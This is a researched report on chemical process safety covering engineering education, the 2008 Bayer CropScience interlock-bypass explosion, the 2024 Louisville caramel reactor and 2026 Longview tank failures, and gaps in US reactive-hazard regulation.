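The owner who designed the relief system had a degree in chemical engineering and sat on an advisory board for his university's chemical engineering courses. T2's plant manager and two operators it hired in 2006 were also chemical engineers. Because so many trained people had missed the hazard, the Board looked at what their degrees had covered.

It cited a 2006 survey by the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University, which found that 11 percent of 180 chemical engineering departments required students to study process safety. Ford, Dahm and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education*, put the survey's figure at 21 percent because they counted only the 102 departments that replied. Either way, about 20 departments reported such a requirement.

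Students may still have learned about runaways elsewhere. In 2010, 74 percent of responding departments covered safety and runaway reactions in their courses on reaction rates, but only 25 percent covered reactivity hazards in those courses. A graduate could therefore know how a familiar reaction runs away without having learned to check whether the ingredients could react in other ways.

The Board asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers and ABET, the body that accredits American engineering degrees, to require awareness of reactive hazards. It also asked the institute to promote its process safety certificate to students. Hall said that regulations typically didn't cover small companies like T2 and that their owners did not know the hazard existed, so education might reach them where earlier recommendations to regulators and large companies had not. Wess Wheeler, an audience member,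 wanted the Board to seek a requirement that plants have documented, working backup systems before starting production. Hall replied that standard design guidelines already covered backups.

In October 2011, ABET approved a broader change covering all process hazards, not only reactive ones, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Applauds AIChE's Response to Including Reactive Hazard Awareness* (2012). *Process Safety in the Classroom*, a conference paper, reports that the requirement took effect with the 2012–13 accreditation reviews. ABET's *Proposed Program Criteria for Chemical, Biochemical* (2025), for reviews from 2027–28, keep the requirement.

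Process safety teaching has increased since then. Ford and colleagues found that the share of responding departments with a required process safety course rose from 27 percent in 2012 to 37 percent in 2014 and about 44 percent in 2023. Coverage of reactivity hazards in courses on reaction rates reached 68 percent in 2020. The new rule probably accounts for only part of the increase, because some of the growth came before it and different departments answered each survey. The surveys also don't measure whether graduates run safer plants.

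Many departments meet the requirement by spreading the subject across other courses. These departments generally expect less of their students than departments with a separate course do. Instructors told Ford and colleagues that the curriculum was already full and that many faculty members had little industrial experience.

The reform also leaves out chemists, because the new requirement applies only to engineering degrees. At T2, a chemist ran the laboratory tests that stopped six degrees below the temperature at which the solvent reaction begins.

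## Bayer CropScience, 2008: a safety interlock bypassed as routine

On August 28, 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. Unlike T2's owners, Bayer knew that the reaction could run away. Its operating procedure included a warning about the danger, and its control system had interlocks to prevent it. But some operators routinely bypassed the interlocks when starting up the unit.

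### A vessel for destroying pesticide

The unit made methomyl, an insecticide that breaks down when heated and gives off heat and gas. Most of the methomyl crystallized out of its solvents, which the plant then recovered by distillation. This left a waste liquid containing up to about 22 percent methomyl. Bayer burned the waste in its boilers, but first had to reduce the methomyl to 0.5 percent. It did this by decomposing the methomyl under controlled conditions in a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater.

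According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report on the accident, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), operators were supposed to start the treater by filling it about 30 percent full with clean solvent, circulating the solvent through a heater until it reached 135 °C, and only then feeding in waste. At that temperature the methomyl in the waste broke down soon after it entered, and the solvent absorbed the heat this released.

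Methomyl would build up in a cold treater and could later decompose all at once, so an interlock kept the feed valve shut until the treater was hot enough.

### The heater and the bypass

The original design temperature was only 85 °C, which turned out to be too low to destroy enough methomyl. Engineers added the heater to reach 135 °C, but more than one operator told investigators that it heated the solvent to only about 130 °C. An operator following the written procedure could therefore get stuck a few degrees short, with the interlock keeping the valve shut.

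Some operators solved this by bypassing the interlock and opening the valve by hand when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the required temperature. The decomposing methomyl supplied the remaining heat, and the startup continued normally.

Bresland told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of John S. Bresland* (2009) that the heater was undersized and that following the written procedure was "simply impossible." The final report is more cautious, relying on the operators' accounts of the heater and stating in one chart that its performance had declined. Either way, Bayer had not fixed the heater and, according to Bresland, had not put the bypass through a management-of-change review.

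Each uneventful startup made the bypass look safer, though it was evidence only about feeding waste into a treater that already held hot solvent and was a few degrees too cool, not into an empty, cold one. The interlock would have blocked the feed in either case, so operators who bypassed it to get past a small temperature shortfall also lost its protection against a large one.

Bayer could have tested whether a slightly lower temperature was safe and, if so, lowered the interlock's limit. A limit of 125 °C, for example, would have allowed the usual startups and still blocked the one on August 28. When AI developers switch safeguards off for an evaluation, they face a similar choice between narrowing a safeguard and removing it.

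The Board's own accounts conflict on whether managers knew about the bypasses. Bresland testified that the practice was longstanding and that Bayer's managers and engineers knew about it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), a press release issued with the final report, quotes the Board's investigations manager as saying that earlier bypasses had happened "with managers' knowledge." But the final report describes management as too far removed from the process to be aware of them.

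The final report also says that supervisors commonly left themselves logged in to the control system so that operators could bypass troublesome safeguards during startup. So some people in authority must have known about the bypassing, even if senior managers did not.

### A hurried restart

The fatal startup followed a long shutdown in which Bayer replaced the corroded residue treater and installed a new computer control system. Management had set no deadline for restarting, but stocks of methomyl were running low and demand for Larvin, another insecticide made from it, had risen. The press release attributes the premature start to pressure to resume production. Many operators and other key staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week, though the Board could not determine whether fatigue affected their decisions.

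The unit was not ready to start up. Someone had left a valve out of a solvent line, a cooling-water valve was broken, and only one of the two centrifuges worked. A pre-startup safety review should have caught such problems, but the team had marked unfinished checks as complete. The operating procedure was an unapproved draft of more than 1,000 pages that did not cover the new control system, and many operators said they did not rely on it.

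Bayer had installed the same type of control system on the neighboring Larvin unit in 2007, with formal training and simulator practice. Managers assumed this experience would carry over to the methomyl unit, so they gave the operators little further training. But methomyl was harder to make, and the new displays used different units of measurement, such as gallons in a vessel instead of "percent full." One operator told investigators that "we were pretty much guessing" at the solvent settings.

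Operators also had fewer experienced people to ask. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer eliminated the supervisors who worked alongside each crew. The technical advisor assigned to methomyl worked days and had no experience operating the unit. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the operating team itself ultimately decided to start up.

The equipment problems upset the balance of the two solvents used to crystallize the methomyl, so the methomyl stayed dissolved. When operators opened the centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the reactor had not made any methomyl. But four laboratory samples taken over two days contained too much methomyl, up to 4 percent in a liquid that should have had about 0.5 percent. Staff did not act on the results, and an operator distracted by another problem did not mention a high reading to the next shift.

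Distillation then concentrated the methomyl in the waste to as much as 40 percent. The plant was also running out of fresh solvent, so operators needed to start the recovery system, including the residue treater.

### August 28

At about 4 a.m., an operator opened the feed valve by hand and began sending waste into the nearly empty treater at about 1.5 gallons a minute. Six safeguards could have prevented the explosion:

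| Safeguard | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Filling with clean solvent | Dilute the methomyl and absorb its heat | Staff skipped it |
| Heating to 135 °C | Decompose methomyl as it arrives | Staff skipped it before starting the feed |
| Temperature interlock | Keep the feed valve shut if the treater is too cool | Operators bypassed it |
| Circulation interlock | Keep the feed valve shut if liquid is not circulating | Programmers had left it bypassed |
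| Samples from the treater | Show whether methomyl is building up | Nobody took them |
| Pressure relief | Vent gas before the vessel bursts | It could not handle so much methomyl |

Staff could not tell investigators who had decided to start without the clean solvent. Habit may have contributed, since the old treater usually still held liquid from the previous run, while the new one was empty.

At the 6 a.m. shift change, the night crew did not tell the day crew that the treater was in use, which is one reason nobody sampled it. Operators started the circulation pump at 6:14 p.m., when the liquid was at 60 to 65 °C, at least 70 degrees too cool. The temperature soon began to climb because methomyl and a related compound were decomposing and giving off heat. The control room operator thought the heater was working, but a closed valve was blocking its steam.

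By about 10:24 p.m. the liquid had reached 141 °C and was warming by more than two degrees a minute. A high-pressure alarm sounded about a minute later. The operator suspected a clogged vent, a common problem with the old treater, and asked two colleagues, Barry Withrow and Bill Oxley, to check. But the new vent had not been running long enough to clog, and the familiar explanation for the rising temperature was also wrong.

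The treater burst at 10:33 p.m. Withrow died at the scene and Oxley died 41 days later. The fire burned for more than four hours. The Board estimated that the treater had contained at least 40 percent methomyl, about 80 times the normal limit. Bresland's preliminary figure had been 20 percent or more.

### Reviews that assumed the interlocks worked

In 2005, a process hazard analysis team had considered a runaway reaction in the treater. The team concluded that the interlock and the written procedure gave enough protection, without checking whether operators used either. It covered 37 parts of the process in 12 days of about six hours each, or roughly two hours per part. Like Morton's supervisors, the team treated a sign of danger (high methomyl levels after the crystallizers) as a product quality problem. It noticed that operators could change control settings without authorization, but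 made no recommendation about this.

The plant had also received an explicit warning. In 1993, under a previous owner, an explosion with a different cause killed at least one worker in the same unit. The investigators recommended revising the plant's rules on bypassing interlocks, including temporary bypasses during startup.

In 2005, OSHA cited Bayer for failing to track recommendations from its hazard analyses. Bayer certified that it had made the required corrections, but OSHA did not check, and an internal memo written three weeks before the explosion listed 48 items still open. After the explosion, OSHA found 12 violations of its process safety management rule, two of them repeats.

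### The methyl isocyanate tank

A tank about 70 feet southwest of the treater held some 13,700 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC), which is used to make methomyl and which killed thousands of people at Bhopal. The explosion threw the treater northeast, away from the tank. Bresland said the direction appeared to be random chance and called the event "potentially a serious near miss."

A steel mesh hung on a frame around the tank had stopped small debris and shielded the tank from the fire. The Board examined whether the mesh would also have stopped the treater, which it calculated took off at about 81 feet per second. If the treater had flown toward the tank at about 30 degrees above horizontal, it could have hit the frame near the top and pushed it about four inches. The gap between the frame's floor and a pipe on the tank was also about four inches, so the frame might have broken the pipe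 and released MIC.

This estimate was deliberately pessimistic because it left out a pipe rack in the way and any energy the mesh would have absorbed. The same model predicted that the blast wave would overload the frame's baseplates, but inspectors found no structural damage. The Board did not estimate how likely the treater was to take the dangerous path.

The plant could, at least in principle, have avoided storing so much MIC. After Bhopal, DuPont began making methomyl in Texas by a process that used up MIC as soon as it formed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported that Bayer and the plant's earlier owners had studied alternatives but not adopted them, citing cost, technical problems or poorer products.

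In a safety-culture case study, H2Tools asks whether fear of MIC had made employees less alert to other hazards. The plant did protect the tank much more carefully than the treater, but the Board did not investigate that possibility.

### Information withheld from responders and the public

When the county's 911 center called the plant six minutes after the explosion, the gate guard said he had instructions not to give out information. When a dispatcher later asked whether the explosion was in the Larvin unit, the plant's representative would confirm only "that we have an emergency in the plant," according to *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2012), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's transcript of an April 2009 hearing. Bayer also refused entry to at least six state and local responders.

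Some of what Bayer did tell responders was unreliable. Bresland testified that, 15 minutes into the response, the 911 center received word from Bayer's incident commander that no dangerous chemicals had escaped. But the MIC monitors near the unit were out of service. Staff in Bayer's emergency center did not know this and took the monitors' silence as reassuring. Some volunteer firefighters went in without breathing apparatus, apparently because Bayer's crew was not using it. Six firefighters and two railroad workers later reported symptoms of chemical exposure.

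About an hour after the explosion, county officials told some 40,000 people to stay indoors, though they still did not know what was in the smoke. Bayer's incident commander had already recommended this, but the Board's accounts conflict on whether the company passed the recommendation to the 911 center. Overloaded phone lines caused some of the early delay, but they do not explain the guard's instructions.

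Bayer then tried to restrict the investigation. It marked about 2,000 pages of documents as sensitive under a port security law, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses* (2009). The dispute delayed a public meeting. The Board consulted the Coast Guard, which administers the law, and concluded that Bayer's claim had no basis. Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, admitted to Congress that the company had acted partly out of "a desire to limit negative publicity" and partly to avoid pressure to reduce its MIC stocks. In October 2009, Congress barred companies from using the security label to hide violations or prevent embarrassment.

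### Recommendations and the end of production

The Board made 12 recommendations. In one, it asked Bayer to require hazard analysis teams to check their assumptions and to consider the risk that staff would deliberately bypass a safeguard. The Board closed that recommendation about six and a half years later, judging the action taken acceptable (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2017). In others, it asked Bayer to correct its operating procedures and commission a study of its control rooms, and asked OSHA to check whether companies had made the corrections they certified.

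The Board also wanted the local health department to start inspecting chemical plants, with fees from the plants paying for the inspections. Its model was a program in Contra Costa County, California, where major chemical accidents at the covered plants fell from 11 in 2001 to none in 2009. But the program covered only seven plants, and the figures can't show how much of the decline it caused.

Bayer never rebuilt the methomyl unit. It spent more than $25 million on changes, including a large cut in its MIC stocks. In January 2011, nine days before the Board released its final report, the company announced it would stop making and using MIC at Institute by mid-2012. The Board's new chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, welcomed the decision but said he understood that Bayer had made it for its own business reasons.

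## Louisville, 2024, and Longview, 2026: an unrecognized hazard and an explicit warning

On November 12, 2024, a reactor burst at a caramel-coloring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. The plant's managers did not know that the sugar syrup they were heating could undergo a runaway reaction, although a laboratory test 12 years earlier had pointed to the danger. On May 26, 2026, a storage tank broke open at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11. Ten months before, an inspection contractor had told the mill in writing that the tank was "not fit for continued service." This warning needed almost no interpretation, though the accident was a structural failure rather than a runaway reaction.

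### A stuck valve in Louisville

The Louisville plant belonged to D.D. Williamson, which the Swiss ingredients company Givaudan bought in December 2021. Workers made the coloring by heating sugar syrup with other ingredients until the mixture reached the right color. Some of the sugar decomposed, giving off heat and carbon dioxide. A vent valve on the reactor let out gas and steam, and the evaporating water carried away heat.

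The CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) describes a batch that ran normally for more than four hours in Reactor 6, a 2,500-gallon vessel. At 2:39 p.m. the vent valve closed. A minute later the control system sent a command to open it fully, but it stayed shut. Evaporation no longer cooled the reactor, and steam in its coils kept heating it for another eight minutes because the mixture had not yet reached its 149 °C target. The control system then switched from steam to cooling water, which slowed the temperature rise only briefly.

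At 2:53 a maintenance technician tried to turn the valve with a wrench but could not move it. A minute later the pressure reached 75 psi, the reactor's maximum rated pressure, and the emergency relief system opened. The pressure fell briefly, then climbed to at least 237 psi. The reactor burst at 2:57.

The blast brought down the control room, 40 feet away, with six people inside. A maintenance technician and a rail operator died, and three other employees were seriously hurt. The reactor's 2,000-pound shell came to rest against a house 245 feet away.

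The CSB could not determine why the valve stuck. The explosion had damaged the valve and the actuator that turned it, and investigators never found the device that relayed the control system's commands. But valves sometimes stick, and a reactor should be able to withstand that. The cooling and relief systems on Reactor 6 worked as designed, but both were too small.

### Why the relief system could not cope

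A laboratory heated samples of the Reactor 6 mixture in a closed container. The largest release of heat began at 117 °C, raised the temperature by 158 degrees and pushed the pressure to 1,509 psi. Much of the pressure came from carbon dioxide, which stays a gas when it cools. Sugar syrup alone behaved much the same way, so the runaway could happen without the other ingredients.

At Louisville, the syrup started to decompose at about 131 °C, below the 149 °C the recipe called for, whereas at Morton and T2 the most dangerous reaction began somewhat above the normal operating temperature. Every Louisville batch therefore depended on heat and gas leaving the reactor as fast as the syrup produced them, and the closed valve kept most of the heat and gas from escaping.

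The relief system consisted of a rupture disk followed by a relief valve with an opening of about 4.2 square inches. According to modeling for the CSB, it needed at least 16.7 square inches, four times as much. Morton's vent had been too small by about the same factor. The valve was the bottleneck, since the disk in front of it had three times its area. According to the same modeling, the disk without the valve would have saved the reactor.

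### The 2003 explosion and what followed

A vessel had exploded at the same plant on April 11, 2003, killing one worker. Operators were warming caramel coloring in a feed tank to 71 °C while doing other jobs, and did not notice when it got hotter than that. The tank had no alarm or relief device, and its vent was probably closed. The pressure rose until the tank burst, releasing 26,000 pounds of ammonia solution.

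The CSB attributed this earlier explosion to overheating in a closed vessel, not to a runaway reaction. But both accidents involved a closed vent, continued heating and inadequate pressure relief. D.D. Williamson had also never done the hazard reviews that an EPA rule had required by 1999. The CSB recommended that the company start evaluating its hazards, and the EPA took enforcement action.

For about ten years, this outside pressure worked. The company adopted a management-of-change policy in 2006 and hired consultants to lead a hazard analysis of its reactors in 2008. The team listed a blocked vent valve as a possible cause of high pressure, which is how the 2024 accident began. But it did not consider that the sugar might decompose out of control, and it listed automatic cooling and the relief valve among the safeguards.

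The team also recommended measuring the heat from a reaction between two other ingredients, ammonium bisulfite and ammonia. A 2009 settlement with the EPA required the company to follow up. In 2012 it tested the full recipe for Product 034, which contained both chemicals and corn syrup. The mixture heated itself sharply and gave off gas that did not condense. A consultant concluded that the reactors used for Product 034 needed larger relief valves, and in 2013 the company installed them on Reactors 3 and 4.

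That test was the clearest precursor of the 2024 explosion. The company treated the result as a property of Product 034, which it considered its most hazardous product because it gave off the most heat. It did not investigate which ingredient was responsible or test its other recipes. Product 484, the coloring in the reactor that exploded, was in production by 2012, but nobody tested it until after the accident.

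Two more tests, one on the syrup alone and one on a recipe without ammonia, would probably have shown that the sugar was the cause. The CSB concludes only that further testing "could have" led to that discovery. The company had done the minimum required by the settlement, which addressed the wrong pair of chemicals.

### Copying Reactor 2

In 2021, D.D. Williamson installed two used reactors, numbers 5 and 6, from a plant in California that had closed in 2008. The company's designers copied the relief system of Reactor 2, which was about the same size and made similar products. They did not know that Reactors 3 and 4 had larger valves, or why. The Louisville plant had no record of how the valve on Reactor 2 had been chosen.

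| Relief valve | Opening (square inches) |
|---|---|
| Reactor 2, copied for Reactor 6 | 4.2 |
| Consultant's minimum for Product 034 | 7.4 |
| Reactors 3 and 4 from 2013 | 10.3 |
| CSB's minimum for Reactor 6 | 16.7 |

Copying Reactor 3's larger valves would have given Reactor 6 a better chance, but the CSB calculated that even those would have been too small. The designers needed to know why the valves were larger, which would have given them grounds to test the recipes they planned to run.

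The plant had several procedures that should have preserved that reason. When it enlarged the valve on Reactor 3, someone listed updating the 2008 hazard analysis as a task but left the boxes for the action taken and the completion date empty. Nobody did a management-of-change review for Reactor 4. The company's own manual called for a hazard assessment every year, but the plant never did another one for its reactors. In 2007 it had cut its ammonia stocks below the EPA rule's threshold, so it no longer had to repeat the analysis every five years.

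The review for Reactors 5 and 6 found that a process hazard analysis was needed, but the plant skipped it because the design copied an existing one. Copying a design can be a sound way to reuse what a company has learned, but only if someone knows what the original was designed to withstand.

By 2021, because of staff turnover, no one working on the design had personal knowledge of the 2012 tests. No employee was responsible for making sure the plant followed its process safety policies. The policies that the CSB and EPA had prompted still existed on paper, but the CSB had closed its recommendations in 2009 and the EPA had ended its enforcement in 2015.

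The supplier's safety data sheet for the syrup, the document that describes a material's hazards, did not mention dangerous decomposition. The CSB found another supplier's sheet for a similar syrup that mentioned this hazard.

Steve Owens, the CSB's chairman, called the accident "a catastrophe waiting to happen," according to Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026). That fairly describes the relief system, but recent batches had shown no sign of trouble. The CSB compared the last batch with six others that were probably Product 484, and none of the six had exceeded 149 °C or 12.5 psi at the same stage. A program for investigating overheated batches, like the one the CSB had recommended to Morton, would have found nothing in those six, but the test results from 2012 contained evidence of the hazard.

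### An evacuation limit without an alarm

The EPA settlement also led the plant to set safe operating limits for its reactors in 2011, on a consultant's advice. The limits for Reactor 6 were later set at 75 psi and 179 °C. If staff could not control a reaction and the pressure approached the limit, they were to pull a fire alarm and evacuate. This procedure might have saved the two workers even after the reaction was out of control.

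Unlike Morton's operators, Louisville's had an instruction on when to leave, but key employees did not know the limits or what to do when a reactor exceeded them, and the plant had not set up alarms to alert them. They stayed in the control room, trying to work out why the pressure was rising. If someone had pulled the fire alarm when the pressure reached 75 psi, people would have had about three and a half minutes to get out.

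The CSB asked Givaudan to test at least one recipe for each type of caramel coloring, set up alarms for the safe limits, and make a competent employee at each plant responsible for process safety. The CSB had found no guidance on sugar decomposition, so it also asked the caramel manufacturers' trade association to publish some. The Louisville plant has closed, and Givaudan is considering building a replacement elsewhere.

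### Three inspections in Longview

The paper mill in Longview belongs to Nippon Dynawave Packaging, a subsidiary of Japan's Nippon Paper. The CSB's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026), an update on an unfinished investigation, describes the tank that failed, G Tank. It could hold 1.2 million gallons of white liquor, a caustic solution that separates the fibers in wood. The mill stored the liquid at about 93 °C, so it could cause thermal as well as chemical burns.

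Weyerhaeuser, the mill's previous owner, had built the tank in 1987 in a courtyard surrounded by workshops, offices and boiler buildings. A former engineer told investigators that this "was the available area." The tank had no wall or basin around it to contain a spill. Its owners had repaired it several times since 1999, most recently in 2017.

The steel wall of such a tank has to withstand the pressure of the liquid, which is greatest at the bottom. The thickness needed at any height is roughly proportional to the depth of liquid above it. If corrosion leaves part of the wall with three-quarters of the thickness it needs for a full tank, the owner can restore most of the lost margin by reducing the depth of liquid above that part by about a quarter. A company that can't repair a tank immediately can therefore make it safer the same day by lowering the liquid level.

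In July 2025 a contractor, Applied Technical Services, inspected G Tank from the outside and measured its walls with ultrasound. The lower part of the walls was well below the minimum safe thickness. The contractor rated the tank unfit for continued service unless repaired, with a "high likelihood/consequence of failure." It recommended an internal inspection and repairs to three of the five rings of steel plates that formed the wall.

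| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | First inspection; contractor rates the tank unfit for continued service |
| August 2025 | Company has the report by this time, according to state investigators |
| October 2025 | Second external inspection; large areas still below the minimum |
| February 2026 | Third external inspection; large areas still below the minimum |
| May 26, 2026 | Tank fails at 7:09 a.m. |

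Between the first inspection and the failure, the company did not repair the walls, inspect the tank from the inside, lower its permitted fill level or take it out of service. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties* (2026), the company kept using the tank for 43 weeks after the first report. The national standard for such tanks, which Nippon Dynawave cited in its procedures, requires an owner in this position to repair the tank, reduce the load on it or retire it. Emails and internal documents showed that the company knew about the problem and discussed these options.

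The contractor's recommendation was less forceful than its rating. ABC7's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) quotes the contractor telling the owner that it "should plan to have an internal inspection performed" to determine how much repair was needed. A manager looking for reasons to wait could have read that as work for the next scheduled maintenance. But the same entry carried the highest priority and described the tank as unfit for service, so the mild wording is a weak excuse for leaving the level unchanged.

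### The morning of May 26

At about 1:55 a.m. a problem stopped the digester, the vessel in which white liquor breaks down wood chips. By 4:08 no liquor was leaving G Tank, but more kept flowing in from the unit that regenerated it. At 6:22 the tank was about 90 percent full. The day shift began arriving around 7:00 and gathered for morning meetings in the workshops beside the courtyard.

Nine minutes later the tank failed, releasing about 900,000 gallons. The wave crushed vehicles, broke down a wall and flooded the ground floors. It killed all eight workers in the electrical shop, two in the mechanical shop and one in the courtyard. The CSB counted nine people injured, while the state counted 12.

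The radio call for the mill's volunteer medical team did not mention white liquor. One responder waded into a pool of it to reach a colleague, thinking it was water, and suffered serious burns.

When the CSB published its update in August, it had not determined how or why the tank failed. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries gave a cause on November 20, after interviewing more than 70 witnesses and reviewing more than 40,000 documents. It concluded that the pressure of the liquid had exceeded the strength of the thinning walls, which made failure "inevitable."

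That explanation fits the measurements, and the rising level may explain why the tank failed that morning. But the CSB has not published how full the tank was in the preceding weeks, so it is hard to say how much the extra liquid mattered. According to OPB's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026), the CSB expects to release its full report in spring 2027.

The state cited 75 safety violations and fined the company $9.18 million, more than three times its previous record. Forty-three of the citations were for running G Tank, one for each week after the first report. Others were for problems with emergency planning and for failing to inspect 14 tanks properly or deal with defects found in them. The department is also referring the case for possible criminal prosecution.

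Nippon Dynawave told ABC7 in August that it was cooperating with the CSB but would not comment on individual findings during the investigation. PaperAge's *L&I Publishes Damning Report After 6-Month Investigation of Nippon Dynawave Tank Rupture* (2026) reports that the company had 15 working days after receiving the state's citation to appeal, and that other state investigations of the mill were still open.

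### Failing to understand and failing to act

The Louisville company that missed the danger in 2021 had dealt with part of it in 2013. After a consultant explained how much pressure Product 034 could produce, the company bought bigger valves for both reactors that made it. This is good evidence that ignorance was the main problem with Reactor 6, and that testing Product 484 would have led the company to design the reactor differently.

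More information made no such difference in Longview, where the second and third inspections confirmed the first and the tank stayed in normal use after each one. Further measurements can help when a finding is in doubt or when an owner needs to know how fast a wall is thinning. But they do not strengthen the wall, and commissioning them can make managers feel that they are dealing with the problem.

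The managers' reasons for not acting are still unclear. Perhaps they thought repairs would be too expensive or disruptive, or perhaps they understood that the tank was defective but not how soon it might fail, and expected it to last until a planned shutdown. The mill had another white liquor tank that could supply the digester, but the CSB has not said whether the mill could have run safely on that tank alone. The workers' union told ABC7 that the findings raised questions about how the recommendations "were communicated, evaluated and incorporated into decisions." The state has evidence that managers discussed their options, so poor communication is a less likely explanation, at least among those who took part.

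The two kinds of failure can also be connected. Managers in Louisville did not understand the hazard, partly because they had not acted on a blank box on a task list or an overdue hazard analysis, and had decided to skip another analysis. None of these lapses looked urgent, because nobody can tell beforehand which review will uncover something serious. A company can make such gaps in understanding less likely by doing its reviews on schedule and keeping a written explanation of each safeguard with the equipment.

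In Longview, the review had produced a clear answer, but the mill had no rule that took effect without another decision, such as an automatic limit on the liquid level whenever an inspector rated a tank unfit. With such a rule, managers could still have argued about when to repair G Tank, but the tank would have held less liquid while they did.

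## American rules on reactive hazards and near misses

Neither of the two main American rules on preventing chemical accidents covered the reactions that caused the explosions at Morton, T2 and Louisville. OSHA wrote its process safety management rule (PSM) to protect workers, and the EPA wrote its Risk Management Program (RMP) to protect the public and the environment. Both rules apply mainly to plants that hold certain listed chemicals. The CSB asked both agencies to cover reactive hazards as well in 2002, and was still asking in 2026. Most duties to report an incident begin only when a chemical escapes or somebody gets hurt, so they leave out many near misses.

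### The 2002 study

After the Morton investigation, the Chemical Safety Board spent two years studying reactive accidents across the country. Its report, *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), defined a reactive incident as a sudden, uncontrolled reaction, with a significant rise in temperature, pressure or gas production, that caused serious harm or could have. Staff searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and insurers' newsletters, and found 167 serious incidents between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed 108 people in all. Nearly 50 of the incidents injured members of the public or forced them to evacuate or stay indoors.

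Runaway reactions accounted for 35 percent of the incidents, and mixing incompatible chemicals for another 36 percent. Only a quarter happened in reaction vessels, and more than 65 percent in storage tanks and other equipment. About 30 percent happened outside chemical manufacturing, at businesses that stored, handled or used chemicals in bulk. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the EPA's rule covered.

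That last figure may be too low. The Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Data* (2003), a release of the study's raw data, says that staff counted a chemical as covered if it was on an agency's list or, for OSHA, met the definition of a flammable chemical. But the rules apply only above a threshold quantity, so some plants that staff counted as covered may have held too little of the chemical to be regulated.

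The Chemical Safety Board's definition of an incident included events that could have caused serious harm, but its staff collected only those that did. They found near misses hard to trace, partly because few federal or state rules required anyone to report an incident unless it had specific consequences. The Board said its count of 167 incidents was almost certainly an underestimate and warned against using the data to infer accident rates or trends.

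Information on causes existed for only 20 percent of the incidents, or about 33. In more than 60 percent of those, companies had identified or evaluated hazards poorly. The staff found only one public database designed to record lessons from accidents, run by Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, and it had lessons for only a quarter of its 12,000 incidents.

### What a list of chemicals leaves out

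OSHA's rule, issued in 1992, covers flammable materials and 137 listed chemicals. Only 38 of the 137 are listed because they are highly reactive. OSHA took these from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association handbook that rated the instability of 325 chemicals from 0 to 4, and it listed those rated 3 or 4. A chemical rated 3 can explode if it is exposed to a strong trigger or heats up in a closed space, and one rated 4 can explode at normal temperature and pressure.

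The association designed the ratings for firefighters arriving at an emergency. The ratings describe how stable a substance is by itself or in contact with water, but not how it behaves with other chemicals or under the conditions inside a reactor. About 60 percent of the incidents in the Chemical Safety Board study involved chemicals rated 0 or not rated, and only 10 percent involved chemicals rated 3 or 4.

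Morton's two ingredients were not especially reactive until someone mixed them. T2's sodium reacted with its solvent only at high temperature, and the Louisville syrup needed only heat to become dangerous. Common chemicals can also be dangerous together. The Chemical Safety Board's *Givaudan Investigation Report* lists a 2016 accident at MGPI Processing in which sulfuric acid reacted with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, and more than 140 people needed medical attention.

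An agency could also list dangerous mixtures, but the list would soon become unmanageable. The 325 chemicals in the handbook form 52,650 possible pairs (325 × 324 / 2). Each pair may be safe at one temperature or concentration and dangerous at another, and industry uses far more than 325 chemicals.

When the EPA drew up its own list, it had clear criteria for toxic and flammable substances, but it found no property that reliably indicated a chemical's reactivity and concluded that it lacked the technical information to define one. Its 1994 list of 130 chemicals therefore included none for their reactivity.

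The Board wanted the agencies to look at processes as well as chemicals. It suggested basing coverage on objective criteria such as the heat a reaction gives off, the type of industry, past incidents or the potential for catastrophe. New Jersey adopted a version of this in 2003. Its rule covers certain mixtures that contain listed chemical groups and would release at least 100 calories per gram when they react. So a regulator can write such a rule, although New Jersey's still uses a list to decide which mixtures a company has to check.

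A criterion based on heat has its own weakness, because nobody knows that the rule applies until somebody measures or looks up the heat, and a company that suspects nothing may do neither. The Board partly addressed this by also recommending that OSHA require companies to consult several sources, such as the scientific literature, software, test results and reports of earlier incidents. But that duty would apply only to plants already under the rule. For a company like T2, the duty to check would have to apply before anyone knew whether the rule did.

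### What the Board asked for and what it got

On September 17, 2002, the Board approved 18 recommendations. It asked OSHA to extend PSM to hazards from mixtures and process conditions, and to require every process hazard analysis to consider reactive hazards, including how much heat and gas a reaction could produce and how fast. It asked the EPA to cover reactive hazards that could seriously affect the public, and to seek authority from Congress if necessary. It also asked both agencies to keep usable records of reactive incidents.

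An explosion at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers in April 1995. The joint EPA and OSHA investigation led to a similar recommendation, that both agencies consider adding reactive chemicals to their lists. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board found that neither agency had changed its rule to better cover reactive hazards.

OSHA's administrator, John Henshaw, preferred to issue guidance and rely on the general duty clause, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards*. The clause, part of the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act, requires employers to protect workers from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. It covers any chemical, which is an advantage over a list of specific ones, but it does not require companies to test reactions or review changes. The word "recognized" is also a problem when nobody at the plant recognized the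 hazard. OSHA can argue that the rest of the industry knew about it, but usually only after an accident.

The Chemical Safety Board has called this approach ill-suited to preventing accidents. After the Louisville explosion, Kentucky's workplace safety agency cited the plant under the state's equivalent of the clause. The penalties totaled $7,000, the same as OSHA's original fine against Morton 26 years earlier.

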